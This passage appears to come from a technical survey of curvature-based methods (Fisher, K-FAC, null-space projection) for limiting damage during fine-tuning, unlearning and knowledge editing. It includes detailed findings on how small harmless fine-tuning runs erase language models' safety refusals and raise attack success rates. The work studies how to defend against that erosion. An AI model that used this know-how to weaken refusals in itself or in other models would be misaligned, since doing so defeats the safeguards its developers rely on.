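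The quadratic approximation predicts damage proportional to $R$ times the squared distance, not to the ratio $R$ alone. *MIXSD* does not report how this product correlates with forgetting, but it gives both numbers for 12 final checkpoints per model. Multiplying them gives correlations with forgetting of about 0.52 at 1.7B, 0.06 at 4B and 0.16 at 8B. Twelve checkpoints is a small sample, but the quadratic formula clearly did badly at 4B. The trivia run with self-generated answers had 16 times the predicted damage of ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic, yet its average score fell by 14.8 points, compared with 66.0 for the arithmetic run.

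A drop in test scores may also be a poor measure of the damage that curvature is meant to predict. In one fine-tuned 1.7B model, 50.7% of the wrong answers on MMLU contained invented names from the training data, and another 48.0% were short template answers with no reasoning. The model may still have contained the knowledge needed to answer many of these questions correctly.

K-FAC did better in a narrower test by Xiao and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget a tenth of the fictitious authors in TOFU, using CurvLoRA, the low-rank version of CurvDelta. For each combination of three learning rates and three energy thresholds, they compared the predicted KL divergence on the data to be retained with the measured value. The predictions ranked 34 of the 36 pairs of settings correctly. But this test is easier than comparing training methods, because one would expect a higher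 learning rate to do more damage even without a curvature estimate.

### Predicting the amount of damage

The same experiment shows how far the predicted amounts can be from the truth. The table gives four of the nine settings.

| Learning rate | Energy threshold $\gamma$ | Predicted KL | Measured KL | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0000000058 | 0.039 | 6.7 million |
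| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00000000052 | 0.013 | 25 million |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.000000091 | 0.074 | 0.8 million |
| 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.0000000036 | 0.041 | 11 million |

The measured KL divergence was also at least 2,400 times the upper bound that Xiao and colleagues derive from the highest curvature left in each layer. A developer who relied on this bound and tolerated a KL divergence of up to 0.01 would have expected all nine updates to pass, but all nine exceeded that limit. Measuring the KL divergence after training is much safer and only requires running the original and trained models on reference text.

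Xiao and colleagues note that the local quadratic model predicts KL on a smaller scale than the measured values, and emphasise that both follow the same trends. However, the error in scale changed with the learning rate. With $\gamma = 0.5$, raising the learning rate fivefold multiplied the predicted KL by 16 and the measured KL by only 1.9, so a single correction factor could not fix both ends of that range. A constant error would be harmless for a projection, since multiplying every curvature by the same number does not change their order.

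Even an accurate prediction of KL divergence would not directly measure how much ability a model loses. In the same unlearning task, with the same model, CrispEdit had a higher KL divergence on the retained data than full fine-tuning (0.75 against 0.62) but a better utility score (61.5 against 58.1). Ordinary LoRA and CurvDelta had almost equal utility, although CurvDelta's KL divergence was more than three times as high.

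*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large error in predicted damage in an unusual setting. Its method teaches new facts to language models compressed to four bits, which store each weight as one of 16 codes, along with a scale shared by a group of weights. Compression rounds many nearby values to the same code, and the range of values that share a code is called a cell. If the available values are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, for example, a weight stored as 0.1 can move anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15 without leaving its cell. Training keeps every weight inside its cell, so rounding the trained weights gives back the released file.

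The rounding grid, rather than the loss, determines how far each weight may move. Liu and colleagues used the Fisher diagonal to estimate how much change the model could tolerate, and found that the estimate was off by a factor of up to 383.

Their other measurements suggest why a diagonal Fisher budget might fail here, though they don't show how much each cause contributes:

- **Some movements improve the model.** Moving the weights from their stored values towards the original, unrounded ones lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.34 to 10.30. Fewer than 1% of the weights left their cells. A Fisher budget counts any such movement as a cost.
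- **Coordinated movements can do far more harm than random ones.** Random movements at a quarter of the full amplitude raised perplexity only from 11.34 to 11.39. But when a training run had already gone badly wrong, moving every weight back into its cell still left perplexity at about 2.1 million. The Fisher diagonal gives coordinated and random movements of the same size the same cost.

Moser and colleagues tested whether EWC improves when its penalty for each layer is proportional to that layer's largest curvature. On a series of image tasks, average accuracy was lower than with ordinary EWC, falling from 55.5% to 51.0% for ResNet-18 and from 45.3% to 33.0% for ResNet-50. One suspected cause is that ResNet-50's sharpest layer had 134 times the curvature of its flattest, which gave it too much protection at the expense of new learning. Using the square root of each curvature, which narrows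 the range, raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 59.0%, but equal penalties still worked best for ResNet-50. The curvature-based penalties made no significant difference on a series of text tasks with BERT-base, an older language model whose layers differed only ninefold in curvature.

### Sources of error

**Sampling noise.** Estimating the true Fisher requires sampling outputs, and a confident model rarely produces the outputs that contribute most to it. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.99, the Fisher value for its log-odds of refusing is 0.0099. Fifty sampled outputs have a 61% chance of all being refusals, which would give an estimate of 0.0001, 99 times too low. If one of the 50 is an answer, the estimate is 0.0197, about twice the true value.

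Noise from the choice of inputs may have contributed to the poor ResNet results. Individual curvature measurements varied by about 5–15% between batches, although the layers' ranking by curvature was stable. When Moser and colleagues averaged the curvatures over three batches, the proportional penalties raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 57.5%, slightly above ordinary EWC. ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at 33.0%, so noise can't fully explain the poor results.

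Small reference sets can miss rare behaviour entirely. If a weight affects only one example in 1,000, a random set of 979 examples has a 38% chance of containing none that depend on it, and the weight's estimated importance would then be zero. This matters less for common patterns in text. Xiao and colleagues got similar unlearning results with reference sets from a quarter to four times the size of the data to be forgotten, and CrispEdit preserved maths scores with only 50 Wikipedia texts. Neither result shows that so little data would protect an ability the model rarely uses.

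Projection can make these errors worse because it selects the directions with the lowest estimated curvature. Suppose two directions have a true curvature of 1, but noise gives estimates of 0.5 and 1.5. Projection keeps the first direction and predicts half the true damage, even though the two estimates are correct on average. This may be one reason the underestimates in the CurvLoRA experiment grew with the energy threshold, since a higher threshold keeps only directions with lower estimated curvature.

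K-FAC omits cross-layer terms, so it estimates the damage from changing each weight matrix separately and adds the estimates. If changes in two layers push the model's output in the same direction by equal amounts, the output moves twice as far as it would with one change, and the damage under a quadratic approximation is four times as large. Adding the two estimates gives only half of that. K-FAC can also overestimate the damage if the changes partly cancel.

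Moser and colleagues measured how much the terms within layers contribute to the quadratic estimate of damage, using updates from image classifiers learning a second task. These terms accounted for 71% of the full estimate in ResNet-18 and 50% in ResNet-50. Omitting the terms between layers would make the estimate too low by factors of about 1.4 and 2, respectively.

Such omissions can't explain the gap in the CurvLoRA experiment by themselves. If a curvature matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the damage it predicts is at most the number of blocks times the sum of the damage predicted for each block separately. CurvLoRA changes roughly 200 weight matrices in the 3B model, so the missing terms could account for a factor of at most about 200, but the smallest gap was a factor of 800,000. The rest must have other causes, such as K-FAC's other independence assumptions, an error in scaling or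 the size of the update.

**Large steps.** All these sources affect the estimated matrix, but the quadratic approximation can fail even when the matrix is correct. In the earlier refusal example, it estimated the KL divergence at only about a sixth of its true value for a large change in the log-odds. Moser and colleagues found that performance on the earlier task improved in two of their nine runs, which a formula that never allows negative curvature cannot predict. They describe the quadratic approximation as rough after five epochs of training on the new task.

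### The largest models tested

The comparison with the full Fisher matrix used a network with only 64 neurons in each hidden layer. The test of cross-layer terms used networks no larger than ResNet-50, which has about 24 million weights, and the layer-by-layer curvature measurements went up to an image model with 303 million.

*MIXSD* extends the evidence on ranking to a language model with eight billion weights, but only for a Fisher diagonal. The comparison of K-FAC's predicted KL with the measured KL used a three-billion-weight model. The study in which the budget was off by a factor of up to 383 used models with 1.7 to 27 billion weights. None of these tests involved safety fine-tuning or used harmful prompts as the reference set.

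## How curvature shifts during training

A curvature estimate describes a loss near one set of weights, but training moves the weights, so directions that were flat at the start can become sharp. CurvDelta measures curvature only once, before training, as does CrispEdit when it makes a single batch of edits. Several methods for protecting refusals also fix their choices in advance. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) splits the weights into safety-relevant and other components at the beginning of fine-tuning and trains only the others. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) works with guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless. It finds the directions in the model's internal activity that best separate the two classes, then holds those directions fixed throughout training.

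Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and its safety loss is $50(y - x^2)^2$, which is zero along the curve $y = x^2$. At the starting point (0, 0), the curvature is 100 along $y$ and zero along $x$, so a projection would block changes to $y$ and leave $x$ free. Moving $x$ to 0.1 then raises the loss by only 0.005, but moving it to 0.5 raises the loss by 3.125. The quadratic approximation at the starting point predicts no increase in either case. At (0.5, 0.25), which is also on the zero-loss curve, the sharp direction has rotated by 45 degrees and its curvature has doubled to 200. The curvature along $x$, which the projection leaves free, is now 100.

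Some projections should stay valid for longer. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of projection as AlphaEdit, but to preserve a layer's output on the inputs it receives when the aligned model refuses harmful prompts. If the projection preserved this output exactly for every weight matrix being trained, later layers would also keep receiving the same inputs, and the projection would stay valid for those prompts throughout training. If it preserves the output only approximately, small changes in one layer alter the next layer's inputs, which then no longer match those used to build the projection.

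### Three conditions for losing safety

Springer and colleagues use changes along the training path to explain why harmless fine-tuning damages refusals. Fine-tuning updates are not random, and the path they follow can bend. A random update should do little damage, because in a model with $n$ weights, on average only $d/n$ of its squared length lies in any given set of $d$ directions. For 1,000 sensitive directions in a model with eight billion weights, that is one part in eight million.

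Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, and $H_{\text{ft}}$ the Hessian of that loss. Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix for the safety behaviour, and $P$ the projection onto its $d$ sharpest directions. The theory requires three conditions:

1. Each of the $d$ sharpest directions has a curvature of at least $\lambda$, and the curvatures of all the others add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
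2. The fine-tuning gradient initially almost avoids the sharp directions: $\lVert Pg \rVert \le \varepsilon$.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them: $\lVert F^{1/2} P H_{\text{ft}}\, g \rVert \ge \gamma$.

The derivation treats training as a smooth flow, $d\theta/dt = -g(\theta)$, where $t$ corresponds roughly to the learning rate times the number of steps. Differentiating again gives the acceleration, $H_{\text{ft}}\,g$. To second order, the path is therefore

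$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2} H_{\text{ft}}\,g + O(t^3).$$

By the second condition, the first term contributes little movement in the sharp directions. By the third, the next term contributes at least $\gamma t^2/2$, with each direction weighted by the square root of its curvature. Together they give

$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t) - \theta^*) \rVert \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon\, t - O(t^3).$$

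The quadratic approximation puts the safety loss at half the square of this quantity. When the $\gamma$ term dominates, the loss is at least about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16. (The published corollary also includes a factor of $\lambda$, but the proof doesn't produce one, since $\gamma$ already includes the curvature.)

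In the two-weight model, suppose the fine-tuning loss is $-x - 2xy$. At (0, 0), training changes only $x$. But as $x$ grows, training also increases $y$, so the path is roughly $x = t$, $y = t^2$. If the safety loss is $50y^2$, whose sharp direction never rotates, the damage is about 0.005 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.08 at $t = 0.2$.

If the gradient overlapped with the sharp directions from the start, movement along them would grow in proportion to $t$, and the damage in proportion to $t^2$. Under the fourth-power law, damage grows more slowly at first, and halfway through training it is only a sixteenth of its final value, compared with a quarter under a quadratic law. This could make a failure look sudden, as Springer and colleagues suggest. It is less clear how well it explains one case they cite, in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps.

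### The limits of the fourth-power bound

The proof does not establish the corollary's claim that the bound holds from time zero up to some limit. The expansion of the path is accurate only for small $t$, but the bound can also fail when $t$ is too small. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the $\gamma$ term exceeds the initial overlap only after $t = 0.02$. The quadratic approximation to the safety loss also has an error that can be as large as a constant times $t^3$, which is larger than any multiple of $t^4$ when $t$ is small enough. The bound therefore requires $t$ to be large enough for the fourth-power term to dominate and small enough for the expansions to hold.

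Real training differs from smooth gradient flow because it uses Adam and noisy batches. The assumption that the original model is already optimal for safety matters less, because an appendix replaces it with the weaker assumption that the safety loss is at least the quadratic form minus a cubic error.

Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections offer only temporary protection unless they keep tracking the sensitive directions. Their main theorem does not show this, because it describes ordinary training and keeps the sensitive directions fixed. If a projection removed movement along fixed directions at every step, it would also remove the drift, so it can fail only if the directions change. The two-weight model separates the drift from the change in directions. The table gives the safety loss at $t = 0.1$.

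| Training method | Fixed sharp direction, $50y^2$ | Rotating sharp direction, $50(y - x^2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.005 | 0.0000005 |
| Projection measured once ($y$ held at 0) | 0 | 0.005 |

When the sharp direction rotates, ordinary training meets all three conditions and still does almost no damage, because the path bends the same way as the valley. The projection does more damage because it keeps the path straight. A second appendix in the paper accounts for rotation by subtracting $\rho t^2$ from the bound on movement, where $\rho$ depends on how fast the sharp directions turn. The appendix gives $\gamma > \rho$ as the condition for the fourth-power law to still hold, but the inequality as written requires $\gamma > 2\rho$. The two-weight model meets neither condition.

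### The overlap score

The experiments test a simpler quantity than the theorem. For each weight matrix, Springer and colleagues take the weight change $\Delta W$ after fine-tuning and compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random matrix $R$. The overlap score is

$$\text{OS} = \left(R\,\text{vec}(\Delta W)\right)^\top F \left(R\,\text{vec}(\Delta W)\right),$$

where $\text{vec}$ writes the matrix as one long vector and $F$ is a compressed Fisher matrix computed from 100 safe answers. Apart from a factor of a half, this is the quadratic approximation.

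Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, then had another model rate their responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. One dataset, "Alpaca Top 100", contains ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, LoRA | Llama-3.2, full | Llama-3.2, LoRA |
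|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School maths, random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

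With full fine-tuning, the financial, medical and explicitly harmful datasets had much higher overlap scores than the summaries, maths and random instructions. Alpaca Top 100 was nearly as damaging as the bad advice, but its score did not stand out clearly from those of the harmless datasets. This is awkward for a theory of why harmless-looking data breaks safety, because Alpaca Top 100 looks harmless. The bad advice is itself harmful, so its effect on refusals is less puzzling.

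With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. LoRA may add new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. LoRA's restricted updates may also strengthen the bending described by the third condition, which the overlap score does not measure.

The overlap score grows with the square of the size of the weight change, so a higher score may just mean that the model changed more. Comparing the score with that size alone would have helped to test this. Springer and colleagues also present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, but a developer can compute it only after training the model, because it uses the finished weight change.

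The experiments did not measure how safety loss grew over time, so fourth-power growth remains untested. They also did not measure $\gamma$, which Springer and colleagues say would take too much computation. That may be too pessimistic, because $H_{\text{ft}}\,g$ is a single matrix-vector product. A developer could estimate it from the difference between two gradients, one at the starting weights and one after a tiny step along $g$.

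### Safety curvature after harmless fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured curvature in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the original, one trained on about 10,000 refusals, and the refusal-trained model after full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions. For each weight matrix, they computed the empirical Fisher on 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and recorded its largest eigenvalue, which they call sharpness.

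In the original model, the loss curvature for refusals was already concentrated in a few directions, especially in layers near the output. In one of the last layers, the sharpest direction accounted for 72% of the measured curvature for refusals and 22% for science questions. Safety training then lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers.

The 100 Alpaca examples lowered sharpness further in the middle layers but raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's output projection, the matrix that produces the feed-forward layer's output. As a control, Guo and colleagues trained the original model on science questions and then on the same kind of Alpaca data. The corresponding rise was only by a factor of 1.2.

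An EWC penalty computed just after safety training would therefore be badly out of date after a short fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning on 100 examples takes only 25 steps at a batch size of 20 and five passes through the data. If the Fisher values changed in proportion to sharpness, the penalty would be about 11 times too weak in the last layer's output projection and too strong in the middle layers. The effect on a projection method is harder to judge, because Guo and colleagues report how sharp the leading directions were but not how far they rotated.

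Some of these changes may reflect the model's confidence, which strongly affects the empirical Fisher. In the earlier one-weight example, raising the probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the empirical Fisher a hundredfold, and then lowering the probability to 0.967 raises it about elevenfold. The 100 prompts came from the set used for safety training, so the trained model was probably very confident on them. The true Fisher would change only about ninefold between 0.9 and 0.99, so measuring it could help separate the two explanations. Confidence alone would probably not make the middle layers flatter while making the last layer sharper.

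### Lost refusals and quick recovery

The table shows how the refusal-trained models changed after fine-tuning on Alpaca. ASAM (adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation) is a training method that favours flatter regions of the loss. Before this fine-tuning, both models had an attack success rate of zero, and their MMLU scores were 63.1 for Llama and 73.7 for Qwen.

| Model and method | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
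|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 59.6 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 67.5 | 57.6 | 68.7 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASAM | 24.5 | 34.2 | 72.6 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 2.5 | 16.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability after 100 examples as mild compared with the loss of safety. That description fits Qwen, but Llama lost 16 points on MMLU, which suggests a more general disruption. LoRA protected refusals much better than full fine-tuning did, though it gave Qwen3 almost no protection in Springer and colleagues' experiments.

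Choosing the 100 examples differently did not prevent the collapse. For Llama, the attack success rate was 63.4% with random examples. With the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, it was 54.5% under one ranking method and 70.6% under another.

Refusals were easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero, while 50 were needed after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with words such as "I'm sorry" reduced Llama's attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. General ability did not recover in the same way. After 5,000 Alpaca examples and the safety repair, Llama's MMLU score was still only 28.1, and its score on the BoolQ reading test had fallen by another 10.6 points. The tests did not check whether the repaired models refused harmless requests.

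Guo and colleagues interpret these results as a routing failure, in which the model still detects harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. To support this, they copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one at the point where the answer begins, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But only a normalisation step and the conversion to word scores come after that layer, so copying its activity transfers almost the whole prediction regardless of where the damage arose. The success of the short prefix is better evidence that the model could still refuse.

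The experiments cover models from two families, with seven or eight billion weights each. A Llama model aligned by preference training instead of training on example refusals was just as fragile. Its attack success rate rose from zero to 67.0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

### How the two accounts fit together

Both papers find that a few directions account for much of the safety curvature, as the first condition requires. But each used 100 examples, so neither could have found more than 100 directions in any weight matrix.

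The two papers disagree more about sharpness. Springer and colleagues describe aligned behaviour as sitting in a sharp, fragile region. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the region much flatter, but harmless fine-tuning still broke the aligned behaviour. Curvature can be concentrated in a few directions and still be low in all of them, and the fourth-power bound depends on its absolute size. For a fixed path, lowering $F$ a hundredfold also lowers $\gamma^2 t^4/8$ a hundredfold. By this measure, the refusal-trained model should have been safer than the original. After 100 examples, its attack success rate was 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for the original, which is an improvement but far smaller than a hundredfold. A model trained on only 256 refusals did worse than both, at 85.7%.

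The papers could both be right if the starting curvature matters less than how it changes. The bound uses the Fisher matrix at the starting weights, so it would not account for an 11-fold rise in the last layer's curvature during training. But the rise could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. Measuring curvature and refusals every few training steps would show which changed first.

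In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues derive a different law, in which alignment erodes with the square of the number of successive adaptations. This need not contradict a fourth-power law within a single training run. On Llama-3-8B, they report an $R^2$ of 0.991 between predicted and actual damage across 30 tasks, a far better fit than in the tests of predicted damage described earlier. That suggests a fixed Fisher matrix can sometimes stay useful throughout an adaptation. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) also gives some reason to expect stability, because it proposes that when later training undoes earlier training, the weights follow a persistent direction set early in the model's history.

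### Curvature during reversion and pretraining

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examines what happens when a fine-tuned model resumes training on its pretraining data. At each step, it splits the change in the fine-tuning loss into the gradient and curvature terms of the Taylor expansion. The gradient term is positive when the two kinds of training conflict directly, while the curvature term can raise the loss even when they don't. In Pythia-70M, a 70-million-weight language model, the curvature term became more important, and curvature along the reverting update rose steadily, as the share of fine-tuning data in the earlier mix increased. This supports the idea that curvature can erase a learned behaviour without conflicting gradients. The experiment does not test the fourth-power law, which depends on how the new task's curvature bends the path. The model is also about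 a hundred times smaller than those Guo and colleagues used.

For larger models, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, measure curvature by trying out steps of different sizes. They take the direction in which the optimiser would move the weights, double or halve the step until the loss starts to rise, and then narrow down the threshold $\eta_c$. The critical sharpness is

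$$\lambda_c = \frac{2}{\eta_c}.$$

Measuring critical sharpness usually takes five or six forward passes and no second derivatives. For a quadratic loss, it equals the curvature along the step divided by the slope. With a slope of 1 and a curvature of 100, the critical sharpness is 100, and the loss exceeds its starting value once the step is larger than 0.02. If the slope falls to 0.5 and the curvature stays the same, the critical sharpness doubles to 200.

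Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness at saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. It fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining on four trillion tokens and through a later stage on 50 billion more. They had expected a rise because the learning rate was falling, and smaller steps let training remain stable in sharper regions. Many fine-tuning runs also lower the learning rate, so sharpness might rise there too. The rise is one motivation for pretraining methods that seek flatter regions.

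The measurements are approximate. The original optimiser states were unavailable, so Kalra and colleagues rebuilt Adam's averages over 100 steps at each checkpoint, and they used batches about 60 times smaller than in the original training. Critical sharpness is also a single number, so it shows that curvature changed but not which directions became sharper.

### Re-estimating curvature during training

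Measuring curvature again as training proceeds can reduce the increase in safety loss. In the curved valley, moving $x$ from 0 to 0.5 with a single estimate raised the safety loss by 3.125. If the sharp direction were estimated at the start and again after every 0.1, the path would follow the valley in five straight segments. Each segment would move the path another 0.01 away from the valley floor, for a total of 0.05, and the safety loss would be $50 \times 0.05^2 = 0.125$. This is 25 times smaller than with a single estimate, and using ten estimates would make it 100 times smaller.

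Each new curvature estimate helps preserve the current model, not the original one. If the probability of refusing has fallen from 0.99 to 0.9, constraints based on a new Fisher matrix help keep it near 0.9. Re-estimation can therefore slow the damage but not undo it, and many small declines can still add up. A developer could correct them by saving the original model's outputs on the reference set and adding the KL divergence from those outputs to the training loss.

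The closest test in safety training uses gradients instead of curvature. Sun and colleagues, who treat safety alignment as continual learning, computed one gradient for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, then removed the part of each safety update that lay along either gradient. They varied how often they recomputed these gradients while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference data. The table includes SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as well as tests already introduced.

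| Gradients recomputed | StrongReject (safety) | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.83 | 3.33 | 73.50 | 64.33 |
| No projection | 63.60 | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.22 |
| Never | 65.07 | 1.50 | 74.93 | 60.81 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.04 | 2.91 | 72.93 | 61.92 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.64 | 3.35 | 72.79 | 63.40 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.59 | 3.49 | 72.36 | 59.89 |

Without recomputing the gradients, the projection did not prevent the drop in SimpleQA. Recomputing them every five steps restored the score and also improved safety. But MMLU was highest when the gradients stayed fixed, and IFEval was lowest with the most frequent updates. These intervals may not apply to curvature, because a curvature matrix may stay accurate for longer than a gradient. Near a minimum, the gradient is small, and even a slight movement can change its direction completely.

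Recomputing the gradients made training slower. When Sun and colleagues trained on example refusals, recomputing at their preferred interval of 30 steps, the run took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training. A run that mixed in general data took 4 hours 5 minutes.

The computation needed to re-estimate curvature depends on the size of the reference set and how often the estimate is repeated. With 256 reference texts and a training batch of 32 texts of similar length, one K-FAC estimate processes as much text as eight training steps. Repeating it every 100 steps adds about 8% to the text processed, while repeating it every five steps adds 160%. Recomputing the eigenvectors of the factors takes additional time. Optimisers such as Adam also keep averages from earlier steps, which can move the weights in newly blocked directions unless the developer applies the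 new projection to the final weight change.

A check that takes less compute could show when a new curvature estimate is needed. Kalra and colleagues also define relative critical sharpness, which measures how far a step that improves one loss can go before another loss rises. For safety, it would measure how far the new task's next update can go before the loss on refusals rises. They used it to study how much pretraining text to mix into maths training for OLMo-2 7B. The measure suggested about 70% pretraining text, while training runs gave the best balance between maths and general knowledge at about 60%.

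The check needs only forward passes on the reference set, but it can't distinguish curvature from a direct conflict between the two losses. If an update raises the refusal loss however small the step, the critical step size is zero and the sharpness is infinite, even if the loss has no curvature. A developer could detect such a conflict by comparing the gradients of the two losses before spending time measuring curvature again.

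## What the reference data protects and what it misses

Even an accurate, up-to-date curvature estimate can protect the wrong things, because it measures only what affects the loss on the reference set. If that set consists of encyclopaedia articles, a direction that matters only for arithmetic will look flat. The loss also doesn't reflect how much people care about an error, so a wrong digit in a drug dose may raise it no more than an unusual adjective does.

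For a reference set made up of several kinds of text, the Fisher matrix is a weighted average:

$$F = \sum_k w_k F_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of text of kind $k$ and $F_k$ is the Fisher matrix for that kind alone. A kind of text that the developer leaves out has a weight of zero. Its only protection is any overlap between the directions it uses and those that the included text uses.

### Changing the reference text

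Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, studied editors that calculate a weight change with a formula instead of training. These include AlphaEdit and MEMIT, an older method that penalises changes to a layer's output on the reference text instead of forbidding them. Suppose an update $\Delta W$ must change the layer's output by $R$ on new inputs $K$, and should otherwise cost as little as possible under K-FAC. The solution is

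$$\Delta W = R\,(K^\top A^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top A^{-1}.$$

The output factor $S$ cancels out, so the reference text affects the update only through $A$, which records the input patterns the text produces. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use only $A$ by design. The result doesn't apply to CrispEdit, which uses both factors.

Suppose a layer has two input directions, one common in encyclopaedia text and the other in maths. A new fact activates both equally and requires an output change of 1. If the reference text is an encyclopaedia and $A$ has entries of 100 and 1, the formula changes the encyclopaedia weight by about 0.01 and the maths weight by about 0.99. If the reference text is maths and the entries are reversed, the encyclopaedia weight changes by about 0.99 and the maths weight by about 0.01.

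Kwon and colleagues made 2,000 edits to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with MEMIT, using four different reference texts. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Reference text | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 59.2 | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| Wikipedia | 52.7 | 35.2 | 14.0 |
| Wikipedia, from a different dataset | 55.0 | 37.8 | 23.2 |
| The model's pretraining mixture | 55.2 | 48.5 | 23.8 |
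| Text generated by the model | 54.8 | 48.3 | 26.8 |

Using the pretraining mixture as reference text preserved 13 more points on GSM8K than using the usual Wikipedia text, although only 0.6% of the mixture was specifically mathematical. The result for code is less clear, because switching to another copy of Wikipedia gave nearly the same improvement as adding code. Some of the broader texts' benefit may come from weaker edits, since the model predicted 83% of the new answers' tokens correctly with Wikipedia, 79% with the pretraining mixture and 77% with its own text.

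The largest effect was on Qwen3-8B, which scored 88.2% on GSM8K before editing. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in one batch, it scored 10.9% with Wikipedia as the reference data and 79.9% with self-generated text. After 5,000 edits made one at a time, it scored 0.2% with Wikipedia and 56.5% with self-generated text. Weaker edits can't explain this second gap, because the model learned slightly more of the edits with self-generated text. But with that text, it correctly answered only 36.9% of questions about related facts that should have stayed the same, compared with 57.3% with Wikipedia. For OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1, the choice of text made little difference to GSM8K scores under AlphaEdit.

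Kwon and colleagues generated the reference text by giving the model one random token and letting it continue, 100,000 times. When they started from the usual beginning-of-text marker instead, the model produced mostly chat replies. They labelled five of 30 sample texts started from the marker as refusals, and none of 30 started from a random token. The samples are too few to be conclusive, and they did not test safety, but the results suggest that reference text that protects maths and code skills may contain few refusals.

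### Memorised text in low-curvature directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) examined what the flat directions contain. Earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorised example is unusually sharp. But the sharp directions differ from one memorised passage to another, so averaging over many texts leaves each of those directions with low curvature. A mechanism that the model uses on many texts, such as one for grammar, produces curvature in the same direction each time, so its curvature stays high in the average.

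They estimated K-FAC factors for OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens and ranked the directions in each weight matrix by curvature. In three late layers, they edited two feed-forward matrices, keeping the components along the sharpest directions, which together held 60% of the total curvature, and setting the rest to zero. CrispEdit ranks directions the same way, but this edit deletes the weights' existing components along the flatter directions.

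| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation of pretraining passages | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Exact recitation of historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| TriviaQA, with the source text | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Science questions, with the relevant fact | 88.8 | 89.4 |
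| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |

The edit removed most recitation and left logic and the use of supplied facts largely intact, but the model got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. In one GSM8K problem, it wrote out the same working as before the edit, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall declined more for rarer facts. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% relative to its starting level. The frequency ranking is only approximate because it comes from a different model.

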